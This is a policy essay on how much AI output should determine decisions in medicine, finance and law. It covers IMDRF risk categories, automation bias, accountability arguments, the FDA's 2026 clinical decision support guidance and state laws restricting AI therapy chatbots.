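# Whether AI output should drive decisions in medicine, finance and law, and what should be required first

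## What it means for AI output to advise, drive or decide

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce diagnoses, credit scores, investment suggestions and legal drafts, and people sometimes act on them without a real check. Patients, borrowers and clients can seldom judge the quality of this work, and they bear much of the harm when it is wrong. How freely institutions should allow the use of AI output in medicine, finance and law depends first on how much of a decision the output determines, which may be a little, a lot or all of it.

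AI output *advises* when it gives a professional information or options and the professional, who also has other grounds to go on, makes the decision. It *drives* a decision when a person formally makes the decision but the output largely determines it. It *decides* when it takes effect without a person approving that case, even if people bought the software, set its rules and read its monthly statistics.

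Suppose three hospitals use a program that estimates the probability that a chest X-ray shows a tumour. In the first, the radiologist reads the X-ray and forms a view before weighing the program's result against the patient's earlier X-rays and the referring doctor's letter, so the output advises. In the second, the program drafts the reports, and a radiologist with two hundred to sign before evening signs nearly all of them unchanged. The output drives what these reports say, even though a doctor signs each one. In the third, the program issues the report by itself whenever the probability falls below a threshold, so the output decides for those patients.

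AI output can likewise advise on, drive or decide a loan application. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 9% chance of default. The score advises a loan officer who considers it alongside the applicant's accounts and the job that starts next month. But if the bank's policy is to decline anyone above 8%, and officers must justify any exception in writing to a superior, they will make few exceptions. The score then drives nearly all their decisions, even though they sign every one. If the bank automatically refuses a phone applicant within seconds, the score decides, although managers chose the 8% limit.

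In the settlement example, the software's recommendation goes through a lawyer to the client, who makes the final decision. An insurer offers an injured claimant $40,000, but her lawyer's software values the claim at $55,000 and recommends refusal. If the lawyer tests that valuation against the medical evidence and the client's need for money soon, the output is advice. A lawyer with several hundred such files may instead forward the recommendation under the firm's letterhead, and the client follows it because she thinks it is her lawyer's judgement. The software has then driven the refusal, even though two people approved it. The output would decide only if the software answered the insurer itself, for example under a standing instruction to refuse anything below 80% of its valuation.

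Within each example, the program and its error rate stay the same, but what stands between an error and the person it would harm changes. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, writes in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), "Two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use are distinct devices". The program's accuracy alone therefore cannot determine whether a given use of it is acceptable.

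There is no sharp line between advising, driving and deciding. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) ranked nine uses of AI in a single kind of legal decision, whether a person who has lost a job qualifies for unemployment benefit in the United States, by their probable influence on the outcome. Assembling files and recognising text rank lowest. Summarising documents, checking draft decisions for errors and grouping cases for scheduling come next, followed by a chatbot for claimants and flags for suspected fraud. A preliminary decision for a human adjudicator and full automatic adjudication rank highest. A 2023 White House proposal would have required extensive safeguards for any system that agencies used to "control or meaningfully influence" decisions about benefits. Martin and colleagues objected that it did not specify where in this ranking influence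 becomes meaningful, and argued that risk may vary more within one field than between fields. Their argument is convincing for the two ends of the ranking. The middle is harder because they ranked uses by type of tool, and a preliminary decision that only advises a careful adjudicator may drive the decisions of a hurried one.

### How medical device regulators grade software

Medicine has had a written scheme of this kind since September 2014, when IMDRF approved *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official led the working group, which according to the National Law Review (2014) also included regulators from seven other countries, industry groups and company representatives. *Software as a Medical Device* covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device, such as an image-analysis program on an ordinary hospital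 computer, and sorts it by risk using a combination of two factors.

One factor is how significant the software's information is to the healthcare decision. Software *informs* clinical management if it sets out options or gathers information without triggering immediate or near-term action. It *drives* clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment by aiding a diagnosis, supporting the safe use of a medicine or device, or identifying early signs of disease. It *treats or diagnoses* if an immediate or near-term action depends on its output.

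The other factor is the patient's condition. A condition is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. It is serious when accuracy is important to avoid unnecessary interventions, such as a biopsy, or when timely treatment limits irreversible harm. In non-serious conditions, accuracy is important but not critical. A serious condition counts as critical if the software is meant for lay people to use without specialist support.

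| Patient's condition | Software informs | Software drives | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
| Serious | Category I | Category II | Category III |
| Non-serious | Category I | Category I | Category II |

Category IV has the highest impact on patients or public health and category I the lowest. A product meant for several conditions takes the highest category that applies. Software for skin cancer can fall in different categories depending on how it is used. Software that maps the structure of a skin lesion and diagnoses it as malignant or benign falls in category IV. Software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement the other information a clinician uses for the same diagnosis, falls in category III.

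These columns do not match advise, drive and decide, because the scheme grades software by what the manufacturer says its information is for, not by what users do with it. Any aid to diagnosis counts as driving clinical management, so the radiologist who weighs the program's result against earlier films is using "driving" software, though its output only advises her. Software can likewise count as diagnosing even when a doctor approves every result. IMDRF listed the user's reliance on the output and ability to detect errors among the things that affect patient safety, but made neither a factor in the grid. Error detection enters the scheme only through IMDRF's assumption that users have a chance to notice a wrong recommendation when a condition is not time-critical. A radiologist with two hundred drafts to sign has little chance to notice one, even if the disease progresses slowly.

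IMDRF offered the scheme as a common vocabulary that regulators need not adopt. Its January 2025 supplement keeps the grid, extends the discussion to software inside physical devices, and adds the degree of autonomy. A user considers *non-autonomous* output when making a decision. *Supervised* output takes effect without approval, but a user watches and can stop the device. *Conditionally autonomous* output takes effect without a user only for certain results, as when software filters out normal findings and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. *Autonomous* output takes effect with no user intervention. The last three are all ways of deciding. Advising and driving both fall under the first, so the newer vocabulary still has no separate term for cases where a doctor signs whatever the software proposes.

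A worked example in the supplement shows how one tool can both advise and decide. The software searches electronic health records for people who may have prediabetes, and its output is advice for the patients it flags, because a clinician reviews them all. Nobody reviews the people it does not flag, and IMDRF noted that this could leave them with no decision at all. The software therefore decides for any patient it wrongly passes over.

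The scheme has lost some official support in the United States. The FDA's December 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of such software, *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)*, drew on IMDRF's work and cited the 2014 scheme in its background section. The agency withdrew that guidance on 7 January 2026, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin reported in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). McCarty (2026) wrote in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* that the step appeared to be in line with a wider relaxation of digital health rules. The scheme itself belongs to IMDRF and is unchanged, but the withdrawal removes a document that had brought its categories into American practice.

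Europe is moving towards the scheme. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for the rule that sorts medical software into risk classes. The existing rule had put many products in a higher class than anticipated, according to Osborne Clarke's *Revised EU medtech regulations proposal sharpens software and cybersecurity rules* (2026). Nada Alkhayat, a Commission official, said that one aim was to match the IMDRF grid, but that it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words", according to Al-Faruque's *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (2026). COCIR, a trade body for makers of medical imaging and health software, says that "inform" and "drive" remain too open to interpretation. It wants the rule to drop that distinction and consider whether a health professional oversees the software. The European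 Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### Oversight labels

COCIR's alternative relies on a human being present, as do the labels most people use for oversight. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) define three of these labels in *AI and Human Oversight*, drawing on 2019 European Union guidelines. With a *human in the loop*, a person takes an active part in the decision and can correct the output as it arises. With a *human on the loop*, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. A *human in command* holds ultimate authority over the system. Kandikatla and Radeljić propose a human on the loop for low-risk systems and a human in the loop for medium-risk and high-risk ones.

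AI output decides when a person is "on the loop", but when a person is "in the loop" it may either advise or drive, and the label doesn't show which. For example, a radiologist who studies each film and one who signs two hundred drafts are both in the loop. The labels describe a person's position but not what the person can see, how much time they have, or whether they are penalized for disagreeing. The labels also don't clearly separate one position from another. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate "in command" with a researcher who reviews an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial and approves, changes or rejects them. Their example of "in the loop" is a researcher who reviews an AI system's choice of trial participants, which is much the same job.

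Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Ben Green's 2022 argument that people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions", so a rule requiring oversight can lend legitimacy to a faulty algorithm. Whether Green is right about a particular workplace can be measured. A *reviewer* is the person who must approve, change or reject an output before it takes effect. The reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs they correct, and their *false-override rate* is the share of right outputs they wrongly change. A reviewer who approves every output is still in the loop but has a rate of zero on both measures.

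### Gates and automation bias

A *gate* is a condition that must be met before a person or machine may act on an output. A *system-level gate*, such as a licence or a validation study, applies to the whole AI system before its use. An *output-level gate* applies to each output separately. For example, the hospital that lets its program report low-probability films could check that each image is of adequate quality and that the patient is within the age range on which the developers tested the program. A film that fails either check would go to a radiologist. A law firm could require someone to confirm that every judgment cited in a draft exists. An output has *decision eligibility* when it has met all the conditions set for acting on it.

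The IMDRF grid can support only system-level checks. It classifies a product once, by its stated purpose, so the classification is the same whether the product is reading a sharp film or a blurred one. It also doesn't estimate how often the product errs. IMDRF acknowledges that there is no broad consensus on how to calculate the probability of software failure, and suggests that assessors set it to 1 and estimate the risk from other factors. This shows how bad an error would be, but only checking each output can help identify which ones are wrong.

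Random checks fall between the two. Martin and colleagues recommend a "human alongside the loop", in which an agency regularly checks a random sample of outputs for correctness and fairness. Sampling can reveal that a system has become worse, and it keeps staff in practice, but it doesn't help a claimant who was wrongly refused if their case wasn't in the sample.

Approval by a reviewer is the most familiar output-level gate, and its strength depends on how the reviewer behaves. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It can turn output that advises into output that drives decisions, and the change is hard to see from outside because the software, the written procedure and the reviewer's job title all stay the same. Regulators have not settled how much weight to give this bias. The FDA removed a passage on it when revising its guidance on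 decision support software in January 2026, as Sheppard Mullin noted. Martin and colleagues recommend that agencies guard against the bias by testing the person and the software together, since evaluating the software alone cannot detect it.

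## Arguments for and against letting AI output decide

People who want to restrict AI decisions mostly argue that a human decision-maker provides more than a correct result, such as a reason or someone to hold responsible. People who want to permit them mostly point to results and to the number of patients and litigants who now get no professional help. Both sets of arguments also apply when a human signs off on a decision driven by AI output, because a reviewer who signs without checking adds little that either side values.

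### Someone to answer for the decision

Anyone who makes a grave decision about another person should be able to justify it and should face consequences for carelessness. Software can do neither, so it should not make such decisions. An engineering manager quoted in *No One to Blame* (2026) said "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". The law supports the point about consequences. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), courts can hold an AI system's owner, maker or user liable, but they treat the system itself as an object, much like a dog that bites.

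Doctors make this argument often. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as answers. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* holds that clinicians cannot transfer their accountability to a system incapable of ethical judgement. Verdicchio and Perin (2022) analyse responsibility in a similar way and reject fully automated systems in medicine.

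Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there are still people to answer for harm caused by AI. In his account, people are answerable for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. Others may then ask them to justify their conduct. A careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation. Kiener applies the same test to a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Its designer wrote software that sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road, and its owner fitted tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash, but both people must answer for it. Kiener concludes that AI makes many people answerable, and that the hard part is dealing with so many of them.

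The philosopher John Tasioulas accepts that people remain responsible for designing and deploying a system, but in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) he calls this responsibility "distal and diffuse", unlike a judge's direct responsibility for a particular sentence. A hospital that uses a program to report chest X-rays illustrates the difference. The manager can explain why she bought the program and who chose its threshold, but nobody can explain why they judged a particular film normal, because nobody looked at it. A patient who wants compensation and a safer program needs answers only from the manager and the manufacturer, but a patient who wants an explanation from somebody who considered her case can't get one.

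The practical side of the dispute is about whether a named party has accepted liability, can pay, and has the power to stop the system, all of which a regulator can check in advance. American Medical Association policy, set out in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), requires developers of autonomous clinical systems to accept liability for the systems' failures and to carry insurance. Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions in a Utah trial, disclaims liability in its terms of service, as the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello noted in a commentary summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The many answerable people Kiener identifies are little use to a patient if all of them have disclaimed liability. For systems with no traceable owner, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025)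 suggests making the AI agent itself a legal person, so that the state can act against it. This problem seldom arises in hospitals, banks and law firms, because someone there bought the software.

### Reasons and a chance to object

A bank or a benefits office has power over the people it decides about. Those people can judge whether it used that power properly only if it gives reasons, and they can correct its mistakes only if it has a way to hear their objections. Automated systems often offer neither, so institutions should not let these systems decide. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan develop this argument in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*. They describe a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-funded carer. A form asked about foot problems, and the assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. An official who heard this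 would have seen the absurdity at once, but the software had no field for the amputation.

Tasioulas adds that an explanation of an AI's output may not justify it. Lex Machina, a program that forecasts US patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers, uses data such as the names of the judges and law firms. A full explanation of its forecast would not give the losing party a legal reason for losing.

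A common reply is that human minds are opaque too. Barocas and colleagues answer, citing the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, that institutions require officials to give reasons precisely because people are inscrutable and prone to error. The same argument supports requiring reasons when a machine decides.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined four possible grounds for a right to have a human decide, including accuracy and the individual's interest in taking part, and found that none justifies it in general. He prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would include due process, privacy and equality. An essay in Psyche gives a reason to doubt individual appeals. If most appeals come from wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved, human reviewers may wrongly raise many of those grades. If appeals corrected 10 wrong grades but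 made 20 correct grades wrong, the process would feel fairer to those who used it but leave 10 more errors than before.

An institution can measure whether appeals remove more errors than they add. If they do, the argument supports requiring the institution to be able to give true reasons and hear objections before a system may decide, but it does not support a ban. The argument is stronger for benefits decisions, where a person who is refused needs to know which fact to dispute, than for diagnosis, where a patient mainly wants the tumour found.

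### Repeated errors, lost skill and widening permission

One flawed model repeats its mistake in every similar case, while the mistakes of many separate professionals partly cancel out. A model can therefore do far more damage than its average error rate suggests. If a system makes *n* decisions, each with probability *p* of being wrong, the expected number of errors is *np*. The standard deviation, which measures how far the actual number tends to be from *np*, is √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)), where *ρ* is the correlation between errors in any two cases. With 10,000 decisions a year and a 3% error rate, the expected number is 300. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 17, and a bad year, two standard deviations above the expected number, brings roughly 335 errors. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 171, and an equally unusual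 year brings more than 600.

Human errors are correlated too, since professionals share textbooks and prejudices, but they also vary unfairly from person to person. Tasioulas cites figures from the book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in which one US asylum judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. A model at least treats identical cases alike, and engineers can fix an error for everyone at once, but the fix may come late. Barocas and colleagues recall that British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over some twenty years on the evidence of faulty Post Office software, which was conventional software rather than AI. With shared errors like this, finding the error quickly matters more than making it rare.

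Relying on AI can also erode professionals' skills over time. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, list the deskilling of health practitioners among AI's risks. Professionals keep their skills by practising, and a system that handles the routine cases removes that practice. They must still take over when the system fails or hands them a hard case, and they will be less prepared to do so. Skill loss also weakens review, because reviewers need the same skills. The AMA defines a qualified reviewer as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI.

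Aviation suggests a way for doctors to keep their skills while using AI. The legal scholar Orly Lobel points out that aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they are on autopilot, and that pilots train for handing over control. Hospitals could likewise schedule practice on cases that the AI has not analyzed. Testing doctors without the AI, before they adopt it and again a year later, would show whether the practice preserves their skills.

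The permitted uses of AI may also expand without anyone deciding that they should. Institutions examine a system closely when they first adopt it and less closely when it changes, while vendors gain whenever its use is extended. Mello warned, in remarks reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), that vendors may push through substantial updates "without attracting the same degree of scrutiny as the initial adoption". At least one vendor already wants to expand. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, said in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) that AI could soon prescribe for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections.

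Expanding what an AI system is allowed to decide is reasonable if new evidence supports each step, just as a hospital gives a junior doctor more responsibility over time. The risk that its role will expand without such evidence depends on the terms of the licence. The risk is small if the licence lapses whenever the vendor changes the model or the task, but large if it simply covers "the product".

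### The human baseline and people who get no help

The alternative to AI is a person who also makes mistakes, yet critics often judge AI against perfection. If a system makes fewer mistakes, insisting on a person causes avoidable harm. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues for a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people. In some circumstances she would prohibit human intervention. She wants regulators to compare humans and machines on performance, access, opacity, how easily failures come to light, prospects for improvement, and liability. She thinks much of the resistance comes from people preferring the status quo and overestimating their own performance.

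Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, use the name "Awful Human Argument" for the claim that using machines would improve decisions because humans decide so badly. They reply that machines make a different kind of decision, one that favours whatever is easy to quantify, so a lower error rate may come from a narrower task. Tasioulas gives the example of Sunstein's argument that algorithms outperform judges on bail, which counts only predictions of who will abscond or reoffend. Judges also weigh the gravity of the charge, the strength of the evidence and the effect on dependants. This objection is strong for bail and much legal advice, but weak for a chest X-ray, where a later biopsy can show who was right. A fair test would give humans and machines the same cases and the whole task, and would count serious errors separately from trivial ones.

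Lobel's aviation example supports a weaker conclusion than the one she draws. Aircraft may use the reduced separation only if their instruments meet set accuracy requirements, so her precedent allows removing human control only after a technical standard is met.

Many people would get no professional help at all without AI. Tasioulas, who does not advocate AI judges, reports backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 80 million in Brazil. In medicine, Managed Healthcare Executive cites a US government estimate that patients who don't take their medicines as prescribed cause more than $100 billion a year in avoidable costs. Pavelle told the magazine that failure to get a renewal is thought to account for about 30% of that and disproportionately affects poor, rural and older people. Pavelle sells a remedy for this problem, but Mello, who does not, also wrote that the access case deserves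 "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". If a service does more good than harm to people who would otherwise go without, forbidding it until it matches the best professionals leaves them worse off.

The worry is that the service will spread beyond people who would otherwise have no doctor or lawyer. Lance Downing, a Stanford physician, told Managed Healthcare Executive that he would be less enthusiastic if AI became the default for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, while wealthier patients kept their doctors. To test the access argument, researchers could measure how users fare compared with similar people who got no help, and how many users had no doctor or lawyer before the service arrived, since the argument applies only to those users.

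### Required signatures

One apparent compromise is to require a person to approve each output. Ben Green, whose doubts about oversight Kandikatla and Radeljić quoted, argues against this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). If reviewers cannot reliably catch errors but are held responsible for what they approve, the rule shifts blame without adding safety. Solove and Matsumi disagree with Lobel on most points but agree that people often review algorithmic output badly. *No One to Blame* uses the term "nominal responsibility" for cases in which the person named on paper has no real authority to intervene. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) describes a further "double bind" for doctors, who bear responsibility under US malpractice law whether they follow a harmful recommendation or ignore a helpful one.

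The AMA calls for a qualified physician who can override the output and who steps in earlier as the potential harm grows. But it would also free physicians from liability for a tool's performance if they had no reason to know of problems with it. It explicitly demands that developers accept liability for autonomous systems, but for tools under a doctor's review it offers only the general principle that liability should fall on whoever can best prevent the harm. A patient could therefore be left with a named doctor who isn't liable and a developer who blames the doctor. Review improves safety only if reviewers prevent more harm by correcting wrong outputs than they cause by changing right ones. Determining this would require knowing how often the system errs, how often reviewers correct its errors, and how often they change outputs that were right.

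### If the system were never wrong

Eugene Volokh, a US legal scholar whom Tasioulas criticises, would accept an AI judge once its written judgments persuaded a panel of lawyers as often as those of human judges. Extending that idea to a system that never errs shows which arguments depend on AI making mistakes. There would be no errors to repeat, and comparison with human performance would favour the machine in every case. Skill loss would matter only if the system broke down. Creep into new tasks would be a danger only where those tasks fell outside the one the system performed perfectly. The access argument would be stronger. The objection to required signatures would also be stronger, because any change a reviewer made would be a mistake.

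Even if AI became more accurate, people would still need reasons for its decisions. Someone whom a bank rightly refuses needs to know what to change before applying again. The case for direct answerability would also remain, if Tasioulas is right that being judged by someone who can take responsibility is a form of respect. He similarly argues that a lenient sentence from a machine might be right but could not express mercy as one person's sympathy for another. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* likewise keeps responsibility with clinicians and their institutions however the technology develops. These are claims about value, and no error rate can refute them. Tasioulas leaves open how much weight they deserve against a shorter queue or a lower death rate.

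A system can also be perfectly accurate at predicting the wrong thing. Barocas and colleagues describe a study by Ziad Obermeyer and others of software that chose patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Black patients tended to cost less than equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated their need. Even a perfect forecast of cost would have passed over the same people. Some questions also have no single right answer. Whether an injured claimant should accept $40,000 now or hold out for more depends partly on how much risk she can bear, which nobody else can accurately judge for her.

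### Permission that depends on the stakes

A middle position between prohibiting AI decisions and allowing them generally is that permission should depend on the case. The AMA wants scrutiny in proportion to potential harm, and a human in the loop "with few exceptions". Tasioulas says a right to a human decision might impose any of three duties: to let people opt out of automation, to let them appeal to a person, or not to automate at all. He gives his process arguments more weight where a decision seriously affects someone's interests and reasonable people could disagree about it. Huq would not use machines for morally charged judgements or for questions with nothing measurable to predict. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging a data-driven rule by how far it fits the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do.

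Lobel objects that high stakes can also be a reason to let the machine decide. If the machine is better, keeping a person in charge does more harm when the decision is graver. She is right that the stakes alone cannot settle who should decide. We can still use them to judge how much evidence to require first, since a mistake about whether the person or the machine is better also does more harm when lives depend on it.

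How much evidence is enough depends partly on whether mistakes can be reversed. A bank that wrongly refuses a credit card can issue it the next week, so it can learn from its mistakes with little harm if refused applicants can complain. A hospital cannot recover the months in which a missed tumour grew, and a lawyer cannot file a claim after the deadline, so in such cases most of the evidence has to come before the system decides anything.

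The weakness of the middle view is that someone must grade the stakes in advance, usually for a whole category of decisions. Renewing a blood-pressure prescription is routine for most patients but dangerous for one whose kidneys have begun to fail. A rule based only on the category will treat both patients alike unless something checks each case for signs that it is not routine.

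## Rules on medical advice and medical decision software

In the United States, two kinds of law limit the use of AI in medicine. State licensing laws determine who may diagnose and treat patients, and federal device law determines which products companies may sell for those purposes.

### Licences for people and approval for products

Practising medicine without a licence is an offence in every US state. Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code, which is typically broad, bars anyone without a licence from diagnosing, treating, operating on or prescribing for any physical or mental condition, or advertising that they do. These acts all concern a particular person's condition, so a publisher can sell a book listing the symptoms of appendicitis without a licence, but someone who examines a person's abdomen and diagnoses appendicitis needs one.

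Like an unlicensed person, a chatbot can offer a diagnosis for one person's symptoms, but like a book, it cannot hold or lose a licence. A state could treat the company behind the chatbot as the unlicensed practitioner, but legislatures wrote licensing laws for human practitioners and left it unclear when a company's software counts as practising medicine. Utah avoided the question for Doctronic's prescription renewals by waiving some of its rules.

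Under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA reviews riskier devices before sale. It permits each product only for stated uses, while a medical licence allows a person to perform almost any medical task. Neither permission replaces the other, so FDA clearance doesn't give a program the right to prescribe. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if both a state and the FDA authorised it.

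Neither device law nor medical licensing law deals well with a professional who relies too heavily on a lawful product. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars the FDA from interfering with how practitioners use a legally marketed device on their own patients. The agency can control what a company claims for a radiology program, but not whether a radiologist signs its draft reports without reading them. A state medical board could discipline the radiologist, but boards act mostly on complaints.

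### Four criteria for decision support software

Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional patient-specific information or recommendations. In December 2016 Congress exempted some of it from device regulation through the 21st Century Cures Act. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
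2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a practice guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely mainly on it when deciding about a patient.

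The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The first two criteria concern the software's input data. For example, a single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. Under the third criterion, the software may influence a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it.

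The fourth criterion comes closest to separating output that advises from output that drives decisions. To meet it, the FDA recommends that makers state who the software is for, what data it needs, and how they developed and validated it. The output should also show the relevant facts about each patient, including anything missing or unexpected. One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The agency considers it a device because doctors cannot tell which information it considered, whether its development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced its suggestions.

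The criteria for exempting software from device rules do not include accuracy, so a mediocre program that shows the basis for its recommendations may be exempt, while a very accurate one that doesn't must meet the rules. This makes sense if doctors who can see the basis catch the errors. But the criterion about showing the basis concerns only what the maker intends, so a product can qualify without anyone measuring how often doctors catch errors.

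### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The agency did not seek public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Commissioner Marty Makary said the guidance would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but the law firm Covington sees no fundamental shift toward deregulation.

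The main change concerns software that recommends a single option. In 2022 the FDA read the third criterion as requiring a list of options, which seemed to oblige developers to offer alternatives even when only one treatment made sense. The FDA has kept that reading, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy, called *enforcement discretion*, covers, for example, software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Such software is still legally a device, so the agency could start enforcing the requirements again.

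Covington points out that the FDA did not explain how developers should judge when only one option is appropriate. Developers therefore make that judgement first, and they have a commercial reason to conclude that there is only one. A doctor has to choose from a list but only has to approve a single recommendation, so the change makes it easier for software outside device regulation to drive decisions. Adding poor treatments to the list would not have protected patients either.

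The FDA also moved time-critical use from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. This changes little in practice, since an alarm for sepsis or stroke was a device before and still is. The agency would not regulate a program that predicts future heart problems from data such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but would regulate the same program if it predicted problems within the next 24 hours. It gave no general definition of "time-critical" for cases in between.

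The FDA dropped a passage on automation bias when it revised the guidance, but it still warns under the fourth criterion that urgency increases this bias. A heavy workload can have the same effect even when no case is urgent. The FDA considers whether the intended user should have enough time, but it does not set a minimum or check the user's workload.

### Classifying three products

The chest X-ray program from the earlier examples fails the first criterion because it analyses a medical image. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid counting as a device, so this program is a device even if a radiologist reviews every result. A different program might turn the radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, without analysing the image. The FDA would exercise enforcement discretion for that program if it drew on well-accepted sources, met the remaining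 criteria and left the radiologist to revise and finalise the report.

The second product is a language model that reads a hospital patient's notes and recommends one antibiotic to the doctor.

- It meets the first criterion if it uses single test results, but not if it analyses hourly readings of oxygen and heart rate.
- It meets the second if it relies on the patient's record and on sources such as guidelines.
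- One named drug fails the third on the FDA's reading, but enforcement discretion applies if no other drug is clinically appropriate. If two would do, the model should list both.
- It fails the fourth if the maker intends it for sepsis, where minutes count. For a slower infection, the answer depends on whether the doctor can review the basis.

The third product is a chatbot that asks a patient about a rash and recommends a treatment. It fails the third criterion because its user is not a health professional, so a chatbot sold for this purpose is a device. If the patient uploads a photograph, it also fails the first criterion, because the FDA counts any image analysed for a medical purpose as a medical image.

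That does not settle what the FDA will require of it. For patient-facing tools, the guidance refers to older policies, some of which leave low-risk software alone. The FDA had withdrawn one of those policies, its clinical evaluation guidance, three weeks before the reissue, and the link now leads to IMDRF's copy. Drafts before 2022 had proposed enforcement discretion for some patient-facing tools, but neither final version included it. Covington expected more clarity from a revision of the FDA's mobile apps policy planned for fiscal year 2026.

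A general-purpose chatbot could give the same patient the same advice. Its intended use determines whether it is a medical device, and its maker may say that it is not for medical purposes. The patient could then be relying on advice that no regulator has assessed.

### State laws on AI therapy

Some states' rules on mental health care now cover AI. Nevada already barred unlicensed people from working as psychologists, counsellors or psychiatrists. *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) also bars companies from offering AI "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would be professional care "if provided by a natural person", with a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation.

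Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts six states with laws on the subject. Moen omits Colorado and Maine but includes Utah, which permits mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and their makers do not sell users' data. The seven laws Ruder lists differ more than the word "ban" suggests.

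| State | In force | What companies may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 2025 | Offer AI specifically programmed to give mental health care, or suggest that AI can give it |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Offer therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Offer mental health services unless a professional provides them or they are part of an approved study |
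| Maine | July 2026 | Offer therapy unless a licensed professional delivers it |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 or January 2027 (sources differ) | Offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Present AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Present AI as providing psychotherapy or as equivalent to a professional |

Only the first five stop companies from offering an AI therapist as such. Becker's Behavioral Health (2026), in *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, reported that Colorado prohibits AI therapy chatbots, but the official summary of *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) describes a narrower restriction. Companies may still offer self-help tools that do not diagnose or treat disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. Therapists face stricter limits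 and may let AI communicate therapeutically with a client only while they take part live.

Illinois also restricts therapists' use of AI. Under the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, they may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, but the Act sets no standard for the review. A therapist could therefore approve every draft unchanged and still comply, even though AI would be driving the treatment. Nevada avoids this problem by limiting AI to administrative tasks such as scheduling and managing notes. Vermont allows much more, including FDA-authorised apps that a professional prescribes or recommends.

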